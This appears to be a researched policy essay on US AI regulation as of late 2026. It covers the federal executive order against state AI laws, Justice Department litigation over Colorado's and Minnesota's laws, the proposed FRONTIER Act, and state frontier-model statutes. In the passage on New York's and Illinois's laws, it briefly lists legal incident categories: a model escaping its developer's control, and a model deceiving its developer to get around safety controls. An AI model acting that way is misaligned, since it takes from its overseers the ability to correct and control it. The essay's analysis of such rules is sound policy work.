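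### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order mostly instructs federal officials, and Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that it does not itself preempt, repeal or invalidate any state law. A president's instructions to federal officials cannot do that, though federal statutes can, as can regulations that an agency issues under a power Congress has given it.

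| Step in the order | What it relies on | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force sues states | The Constitution and existing federal law | A court has to agree |
| States with "onerous" AI laws lose leftover broadband money | The statute that created the program | Congress did not make the money depend on AI laws |
| Agencies consider similar conditions on other grants | Each grant's own statute | Many statutes may not allow it |
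| The Federal Communications Commission considers a disclosure standard for AI models | Communications law | It is doubtful that this law covers AI models |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its ban on deception preempts state law | The FTC Act | A policy statement is not a binding rule |

The task force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The Court held that a state law is not invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere. An AI law that treats local and out-of-state companies alike is therefore hard to challenge on this ground. The task force could also argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state law, but few federal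 regulations concern AI models.

The attorney general set up the task force on January 9, 2026, in the Department of Justice memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* predicted slow progress, because the Commerce Department would first have to refer a law, the Justice Department would have to sue, and a judge would have to grant an injunction. However, the order directs the task force to challenge state laws "including, if appropriate," those on the Commerce Department's list, so the lawyers need not wait for a referral.

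The funding conditions depend on the list, which the department was due to publish by March 11. They apply to BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left after states have paid for networks, and only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". For other grants, a state that already had an AI law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money, in effect accepting a moratorium by contract without a vote in Congress.

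Congress decides how agencies may spend money, and a president who adds conditions that Congress did not authorize risks a lawsuit. Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement* reported that a federal judge in Rhode Island permanently barred the administration from making public safety grants depend on states' cooperation with immigration enforcement. The ruling does not bind other courts in a dispute about AI, and the broadband statute has its own wording, but the question of whether the administration may add its own conditions is much the same. Even without a court's approval, a threat to withhold funds can stop a state AI bill if a legislator decides that the bill is not worth the risk to a rural broadband project.

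The order called for an FTC policy statement within 90 days, but the commission did not vote to seek comment on a draft until July 1. The theory is that a state that requires a company to alter a model's truthful outputs forces it to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the draft treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has opposed each of these steps, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

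That reply is a little too broad, since a valid federal rule can displace a conflicting state law. But the FTC proposed a statement of its views, not a rule, and a court would decide for itself whether the laws conflict. To find a conflict, it would first have to conclude that avoiding discrimination requires a model to produce falsehoods, which is far from obvious for a system that ranks job applicants. Colorado had also already repealed the law that the draft targeted (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

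### Colorado and Minnesota

The Justice Department has gone to court over at least two state AI laws, Colorado's and Minnesota's, and in both cases Elon Musk's company xAI had sued first.

Colorado's law, passed in 2024, required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, xAI asked a federal court on April 9 to block the law before it took effect, and the Justice Department joined the case with its own complaint. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* described this as apparently the first federal attempt under the order to invalidate a state AI law.

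xAI relied mainly on the First Amendment, arguing that Colorado's law would force it to change what its chatbot Grok says about race. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorizing discrimination based on race, sex and religion. This argument is separate from preemption. If it succeeded, it would defeat antidiscrimination rules like Colorado's, but it would not help the government against a state law that requires developers to publish safety plans. The department's public statements had the same focus. Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general, accused the state of advancing "a radical, far left worldview", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

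No judge appears to have ruled on either argument about the law's constitutionality. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports an agreement under which xAI would wait to seek an injunction until the state had finished writing its regulations, and Colorado would not enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on that request. *AI State Legislation*, an online digest of state laws, describes a magistrate judge's April 27 order temporarily blocking enforcement, which may simply have put the agreement into effect.

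On May 14, three weeks after the Justice Department joined the case, Governor Jared Polis signed a much lighter replacement that relies on notices to consumers. EPIC objected that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but it was probably not the main cause. Polis had expressed reservations about the original law from the start and had called a special session to amend it in August 2025, months before the executive order. The legislature had also postponed the original law once.

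Minnesota's law bans "nudification" technology, which generates realistic images of people's intimate parts from ordinary photographs. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the penalty is $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the ban restricted speech. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the Justice Department had filed in support of the company.

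The executive order tells officials not to recommend that Congress preempt state child safety laws, and a ban on nudification tools protects children among others. But that instruction covers only the recommendation to Congress and does not limit whom the Justice Department may sue or support.

The court refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. It found no irreparable harm and gave weight to xAI's delay of almost three months after the law passed. The judge wrote "without hesitation" that the balance of interests heavily favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The ruling gives little guidance to other states because the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment question. xAI appealed the same day.

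### Federal duties in exchange for state laws

The order also called for a legislative proposal, and the White House published one on March 20, 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The proposal had no legal force. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model showed unprecedented hacking ability. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, administration officials then began talking very differently about AI's national security risks, which they had dismissed for months.

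On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have had to prepare a risk plan before releasing a powerful model and report serious safety incidents. The draft also protected whistleblowers and provided for independent organizations to check developers' work, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

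The draft answered two objections to the 2025 moratorium. It regulated private companies, as *Murphy* requires, and it left alone most state laws on how people use AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* still describes opposition from industry, civil society and labor. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of the most advanced models, but thought its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good as written. Its freeze on state rules covered AI development generally, while the federal duties applied to only a handful of companies, so for three years nobody could have made new rules on the development of smaller models unless Congress acted again.

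Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with four other members, two from each party. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not place new substantive obligations on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for people and businesses that use AI, laws protecting minors, and control over their own purchases of AI. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, praised the "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

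The federal duties would grow with the size of the developer. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on it. Companies that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an annual audit. Those with $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a federally licensed organization to assess them continuously. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

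The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power no federal agency now has for AI. The bill defines such a risk by a threshold of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. At a hearing, the burden would be on the Secretary to justify the order, whereas in California's hearings on driverless cars the burden is on the company.

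Harms below that threshold would be left largely to states, but it is not entirely clear what states could do about them. A state could regulate a hospital that uses a chatbot, because the bill preserves rules for deployers. But the companies that develop the best-known chatbots also offer them directly to the public. If a court treated such a company as a developer even when it was serving customers, the state could lose some of its power over the product. The driverless-car bill has a similar problem, since one company may be both the manufacturer and the taxi operator.

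The word "new" is ambiguous too. It could protect state obligations that already existed when Congress passed the bill, or it could mean any obligation beyond the federal ones. Trahan's summary favors the second reading, because it says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced AI models. But a court would start from the statute's text and might give the summary little weight.

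### After the midterm elections

The FRONTIER Act is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith write that Democrats are set to control both chambers from then, and that the patchwork of state laws will probably survive the change, though a federal standard has become more possible.

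On November 19 Trahan moved closer to the states' position with a new outline that calls for "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Three other House members published their own outline the same day (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so Trahan's bill will have competition.

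Under such a floor, someone would have to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. Suppose federal law requires an annual audit, and a state requires no audit but makes developers report a wider range of incidents. A company could claim that the state law is weaker overall, while the state could insist on comparing each requirement separately, which would preserve more state law.

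A bill also needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the threat of a veto as an opportunity for light regulation. The threat could equally result in no law, because the president wants a ceiling with few federal duties and leading House Democrats want a floor with substantial duties. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued in June that the administration could not preempt state law without bipartisan compromise, and the election has strengthened that argument. States remain free to act while there is no federal law, so delay helps supporters of strict state laws more than it helps AI companies.

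### The case for one national rule

A single national rule makes more sense for AI developers than for robotaxi companies, which can follow each state's rules locally. A developer trains one large model and sells it everywhere, because training costs too much to repeat for each state. A state that regulates how companies train or test models therefore affects the models sold in the whole country. If several states do this, the strictest may set the national rule, and people in other states cannot vote for or against the legislators who wrote it.

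The federal government also knows more about the most serious risks. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes scientists and classified information that a state agency is unlikely to have. A federal order to suspend such a model would apply nationwide at once. A developer's safety staff might also spend their time under fifty sets of rules writing similar reports for different states instead of fixing the problem.

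The executive order also argues that a patchwork of state laws is especially hard on start-ups, which cannot hire lawyers to follow every legislature. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* (Londono, 2026) calls a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", based on experience with other digital technologies. Obernolte and Trahan likewise cited the need for greater uniformity when they released their June draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

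These are good reasons for a federal ceiling on the development of the most powerful models, provided that the federal rule is adequate and enforced. They are much weaker reasons for stopping state rules on how a landlord, an insurer or a school uses AI, because those users mostly operate locally and already follow state law. The start-up argument barely applies to state laws on the largest models, because a small company will never be subject to them.

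Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck for the industry, as critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration have. A company that dislikes Colorado's rules can sell in other states while it contests them, but if a federal agency refuses approval, the company can't sell anywhere in the country.

A federal floor would give up much of the uniformity of a single national rule. If three states each went beyond the floor in a different way, a developer would face four sets of rules. States with weaker protections would no longer add to that number, because the federal minimum would apply there.

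### What earlier technologies suggest

Fu and Phillips-Robins evaluated the case for preempting state AI laws by looking at how Congress handled earlier technologies. Congress supplied a federal rule, and it usually acted after state laws had started to multiply but before states had become attached to them.

Vehicle emissions rules fit this pattern closely. California set the first limits in the early 1960s because of the smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers at first argued that California was a special case and other states didn't need such rules. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own, the industry asked for national standards. Congress authorized federal rules in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, but let California seek a waiver to keep its own. Carmakers found they could accept two standards, but not more.

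Food labeling followed a similar course. By the late 1980s many states were considering labeling bills, and manufacturers asked Congress to preempt them. States feared that federal rules would be weak and enforcement distant. Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. This arrangement won over the first Bush administration. The FRONTIER Act offers state attorneys general a similar bargain.

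Aviation is the clearest case of a national market, because one flight can cross several states. In 1958 Congress put the use of airspace under an exclusive federal system. When it later loosened its economic rules for airlines, it barred states from imposing their own.

Less than a month after Vermont's labeling rule for genetically modified food took effect, a federal law replaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins think three conditions explain Congress's response: Vermont stood alone, experts widely thought its rule was misguided, and the rule looked likely to spread. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending.

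When the study appeared in September 2025, its authors thought that AI met few of these conditions. Some have changed since then.

| Condition in earlier cases | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A federal rule replaces state rules | Met by the FRONTIER Act, but not by the 2025 moratorium or the executive order |
| State laws have begun to multiply | Met for the largest models, which three states now regulate |
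| State laws conflict | Mostly not met, because the three laws impose similar duties |
| States are not yet attached to their laws | Probably still met, since all three laws are recent |
| Companies sell in one national market | Met for developing models, but not for most uses of them |
| One state's flawed rule is about to spread | Not met, since Colorado has replaced its law |
| Industry and supporters of regulation can agree on a deal | Partly met, with sponsors from both parties but critics on both sides |

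The second condition has changed most. In 2025 three states were still considering bills on the most advanced models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws now enacted in California, New York and Illinois, all of which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Carmakers began asking for national standards at roughly the same stage. The state laws also help to explain why the FRONTIER Act concentrates on the same three subjects.

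The similarity of the three laws weakens the complaint about a patchwork, but it should also make a federal law easier to write, since Congress could adopt requirements that developers already have to meet. The emissions case suggests a compromise between a ceiling and Trahan's floor, in which Congress could set a national rule and let one state apply for permission to exceed it. Developers would then face at most two standards.

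The study concentrates on cases in which Congress did preempt state law, so it is better evidence of how Congress preempts than of how often, which limits any forecast based on it. Driverless vehicles seem to meet several of the same conditions, yet members of Congress have failed to override the states on them since 2017. AI bills have some advantages that the driverless-vehicle bills lacked, including the alarm over Mythos and a national market for models. But they also face a president and an incoming Congress that disagree about what the federal rule should require.

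## State AI laws so far: what has been restricted, and what has been withdrawn

*Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reported in June that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, despite the executive order against state AI laws. Most of the resulting restrictions apply to products that people already use. The largest retreat was in Colorado, which replaced the broadest state AI law in the country before it took effect.

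### No permit to revoke

California took Waymo off its freeways by restricting a permit. States cannot do this to chatbots because they do not license them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without applying to any state, and its competitors released theirs the same way. To stop some use of a chatbot, a state must pass a new law or find an older one that the product already breaks.

A new restriction counts as a rollback if people were already using the technology in the way it restricts. Until Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, people there could use therapy chatbots because no law forbade it. If the legislature had acted before any company offered the service, it would have refused permission in advance instead of withdrawing it. Laws on catastrophic risk are a mixed case because the models they cover are in wide use, but the disasters they are meant to prevent have not happened.

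Without permits to revoke, states have little opportunity to withdraw permission for a particular AI system. The nearest examples are from early 2025, when Texas, New York and Virginia barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices. A governor can do that as an employer, without a new statute, but residents could still use DeepSeek on their own phones.

Counts of state AI laws depend on what they include. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise from one law in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. Fu and Phillips-Robins use a count of 107 laws in 41 states for 2024. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures in 38 states in the first half of 2025.

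These totals overstate how much states have restricted, because they include laws that restrict no one. In 2024, sixteen states set up bodies to study AI, and fifteen created programs to fund research into its uses.

### Bans on uses already on the market

Sexual deepfakes are the use of AI that states have banned most often. Twenty-two states passed such laws in 2024, and others have followed, including Utah, whose 2026 law created a Digital Voyeurism Prevention Act, according to Best Law Firms' *State AI Regulation Continues to Tighten in Utah, Iowa, Connecticut and Colorado*. Congress's TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish such images without consent and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) notes that no other federal AI bill has won such overwhelming support.

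These bans are politically easy because the victims are identifiable, few people will defend the use in public, and a company can usually comply without giving up its main product. Minnesota's law, which xAI is challenging in court, is more contentious because it applies to the companies that supply the tools as well as to the people who misuse them.

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. They may still use AI for scheduling and notes. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Some therapy apps responded by blocking users in Illinois. The law does not stop people from asking a general chatbot for advice about depression, so it has probably changed the AI therapy business more than people's habits.

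Rent-setting software collects data from many landlords and recommends a rent to each. Much of it is older and simpler than today's AI, but it raises the same question of whether a state can ban a profitable, established use. Critics argue that competing landlords who follow one program's recommendations are in effect fixing prices. San Francisco banned the software in 2024, other cities followed, and in October 2025 New York became the first state to ban it. RealPage, the best-known vendor, sued New York the next month on free-speech grounds. Colorado's legislature passed a ban in 2025, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it.

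Courts can also undo a ban. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of seventeen states that in 2024 restricted the use of AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it. California went beyond disclosure and prohibited some deceptive election deepfakes. A federal judge struck down two of its laws in August 2025, one of them under the First Amendment.

### New conditions on chatbots and automated decisions

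Most state restrictions on AI tighten the conditions companies must meet while keeping the product legal. Chatbots have attracted the most activity in 2026, with Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon passing laws by June on how chatbots may interact with people, especially children. In 2025, California and New York regulated companion chatbots, which maintain an ongoing relationship with a user. Both Republican and Democratic legislatures have passed these laws.

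Many of the laws require a company to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Connecticut's goes further by barring companion chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18 unless the developer has programmed the chatbot not to encourage self-destructive behavior and has given parents tools to manage its use, according to Levy.

Other laws deal with software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Connecticut's law, which the governor signed on May 29, 2026, requires employers to tell applicants and employees when they are interacting with AI. Illinois changed its human rights law to prohibit employment discrimination through AI and to require notice. Texas considered a law as broad as Colorado's but narrowed it before passing it in 2025. The final law confirms that existing antidiscrimination law applies to AI, prohibits intentional violations of constitutional rights, and requires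 state agencies to disclose their own use of AI.

California instead wrote rules on automated decisions under its existing privacy statute. They take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's replacement law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's rules apply when software replaces or largely replaces a human decision, while Colorado's law applies when software materially influences one. An employer whose recruiter reads every application but relies on a computer's ranking might be covered in Colorado and not in California.

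Some states have also made developers mark AI-generated content. Connecticut, Washington and Utah require developers to embed data in images and video so that people can check whether AI created or altered them.

### Enforcement so far

States have so far relied more on old laws than on new ones to act against AI companies. In 2024 the Texas attorney general used the state's deceptive trade practices law to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies over the very low error rate it advertised for an AI tool it sold to hospitals. In 2025 Massachusetts, also using existing law, obtained $2.5 million from the student lender Earnest over claims that included the discriminatory effects of its automated underwriting. Such lawsuits are also the closest thing states have to targeted withdrawal of privately used AI, since they bind one company without restricting the technology itself.

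New York City's experience suggests that a specific AI law can have little effect if nobody complains. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to notify applicants. Applicants screened out by software seldom know enough to complain, and in 2025 the state comptroller found that the city agency enforcing the law had received only a handful of complaints and had missed likely violations.

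Many of the newer laws have no enforcement record yet. New York's and Illinois's laws on the largest AI developers, and Colorado's on automated decisions, all take effect on January 1, 2027.

### Duties on the largest developers

California, New York and Illinois regulate companies that develop frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

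| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death may be imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
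| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Filing required to operate | None | Every two years | Every year |

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois laws set nearly the same threshold for catastrophic risk as the federal FRONTIER Act would: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

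The developer must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments when it releases a new model. A system card, the document that companies already publish with a model, is enough. The developer must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company, normally every three months.

The duty to report incidents under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is narrower than it may sound. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt, so a theft that has not yet led to harm would not count. The same requirement applies to a loss of control over a model. The only category that requires no injury is a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases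 catastrophic risk.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an audit requirement. Each year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it qualifies, whichever is later, a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

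Companies fought these laws less than they had fought earlier ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously and was opposed by only five senators, according to the Daily Herald. Large developers already voluntarily do much of what it requires. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July, Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. If that is right, avoiding all three would be costly for a developer.

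Both newer laws also allow for a federal standard. New York may accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of compliance with its whole act if the standard includes equivalent audits.

### Whether a state could halt a released model

None of the three laws appears to let an official order a released model off the market because it is dangerous. Each state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to it, so it is unlikely to make a company withdraw a successful product.

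Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a permit, but the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and the people to contact, and the state does not evaluate the model before accepting it. New York's new AI office can act, after notice and a hearing, against a developer that fails to file, submits false information or does not pay its share of the office's costs. The model's behavior is not one of these grounds.

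A state might put pressure on a developer through the developer's own safety framework. If the framework commits the company to withdrawing a model that crosses a danger threshold, and the company keeps selling it, the company has broken the law. But the remedy is still a penalty, and a company that foresees this can write a vaguer framework.

An attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction under an older law, such as a consumer protection statute, since the RAISE Act expressly leaves existing remedies in place. An injunction would require evidence and a judge's agreement, and a case about a novel harm could take months. By contrast, California's DMV took Waymo off the freeways six days after an incident, without going to court.

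New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or very costly incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators, and the final law does not include that ban. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving a limit of $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law and $3 million each time after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

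### SB 1047 and other vetoes

California came closer to creating a power to halt models in 2024. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training a model, developers would have had to build in the ability to shut it down fully. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

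Supporters argued that a company able to build such a model could afford to check whether it was dangerous. Opponents, including large AI companies and investors, said developers cannot foresee every misuse. They also said the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly, since a developer cannot shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that a smaller model could be just as dangerous.

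Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The new law still focused on the largest developers but replaced the limits on release with duties to publish and report. New York's bill changed in much the same way over six months. Both governors accepted transparency requirements but refused a rule that could have kept a model off the market.

In 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia also vetoed a broad bill that resembled Colorado's law on automated decisions. That year Newsom vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers. In June 2026, California legislators were advancing a new version, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would bar employers from relying solely on AI for such decisions.

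Federal pressure has sometimes stopped a bill before it reached a governor. In Utah, the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to a bill modeled on the California and New York laws, and the bill stalled. In Florida, the House refused to advance Governor Ron DeSantis's proposals on chatbots. The speaker, Daniel Perez, said President Trump had made clear that the federal government should be in charge. Both are Republican states, where the president's opposition carries more weight. Illinois, which has a Democratic governor, passed its bill a few months after the Utah memo.

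### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 205, applied to AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance or medical care. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, intentional or not. Those that used them also had to run a risk management program and complete a yearly impact assessment that covered how each system might discriminate. People could appeal decisions that went against them.

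Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat, sponsored the bill and drew on a similar one in Connecticut. The Connecticut bill failed, reportedly after the governor threatened a veto, which left Colorado on its own.

Governor Jared Polis, who signed Colorado's AI law, was the first person to press for changes to it. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he sent legislators a letter about his reservations in May 2024 and had told reporters that the start date, February 1, 2026, left time for improvements. In the letter, he also asked Congress for a federal law that would "limit and preempt" differing state rules, according to the R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*. In 2025 he supported the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, while Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed it.

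Technology companies and trade groups wanted most of the act removed. The Colorado Technology Association complained that the act's definition of AI could cover all software, and that people would appeal any decision they disliked because they could not tell which ones resulted from discrimination. School officials said they could not afford to comply. Consumer advocates thought the act was too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology criticized its enforcement provisions and its exemption for small businesses, but said the act was about as good as he could have hoped for.

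Rodriguez tried to revise the act in the regular session of 2025 and gave up when few of the parties backed his version. That August, Polis put the subject on the agenda of a special session about the state budget. More than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence the new bill, according to an Axios analysis quoted in Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*.

Legislators announced a deal, but it fell apart over who would pay for harm. An amendment would have made developers and the businesses using their systems jointly liable, so an injured person could collect full damages from either. Technology companies warned that AI development would leave the state. The sponsors replaced the entire bill with a delay of the 2024 act until June 30, 2026, and the Senate passed it 32 to 2, according to TSS Colorado's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation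 of Colorado AI law*. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored both the act and the rewrite, took her name off the bill in frustration.

In October 2025, on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Polis convened a working group that included business and consumer representatives and met largely in private. The group published a draft in March 2026, and legislators introduced it as SB 189 on May 1, less than two weeks before the session ended. The Senate gave final approval by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed the bill on May 14.

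The new law eliminates the duty of reasonable care, risk management programs and annual impact assessments. From January 1, 2027, companies that use automated technology to influence an important decision must notify people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain what part the technology played. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a review by a human with authority to overrule the system, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

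Developers must give their business customers a description of a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. People can still sue under older antidiscrimination laws, and the new law divides fault between developer and user instead of making each liable for the full damages.

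The 2024 act applied to systems that infer something from their inputs, while its replacement also covers simpler software, such as a program that checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). But the new act exempts many health care organizations, treats insurers that follow existing state rules on algorithms as compliant, and excludes federally regulated medical devices.

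Rodriguez had wanted to bring back impact assessments, with some legal protection for companies that completed them. He dropped the idea because venture capitalists and start-ups objected and any change might have broken the working group's compromise, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026). He told a committee that the new bill was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". Start-ups had a fair argument that large firms can absorb the cost of an assessment more easily. But an assessment can find a biased system before it rejects anyone, whereas a notice helps only people who have already lost the job or loan and have time to pursue it.

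Federal pressure contributed to this retreat but was secondary, since Polis's objections and the first delay came before the executive order. xAI's April lawsuit, which the Justice Department joined, cannot have shaped most of SB 189, because the working group had published its draft in March. The bill was virtually identical to that draft except for a shorter period in which companies could fix violations, according to the Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026).

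The lawsuit may have made the bill easier to pass. Weiser agreed not to enforce the 2024 act while the case was pending, which left the act's defenders with less to protect, and the sponsors said that repealing it would make the lawsuit moot. Rodriguez blamed both the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent and the Trump administration's change of direction. The money seems the better explanation, since lobbying defeated the 2025 rewrite before the federal government took any action against the state.

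The long wait before the 2024 act took effect also helped its opponents. Companies could estimate what it would cost them and had almost two years to lobby. No job applicant had yet benefited from it, so no one could defend it as a beneficiary. Similarly, few people defended the bans on police facial recognition in New Orleans and Virginia.

Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, so its repeal did not free companies from any duty they had been performing. The state's statutes became more permissive in 2026, but the requirements in force for software that screens job and loan applicants will be slightly stricter from January 2027 than they have ever been.

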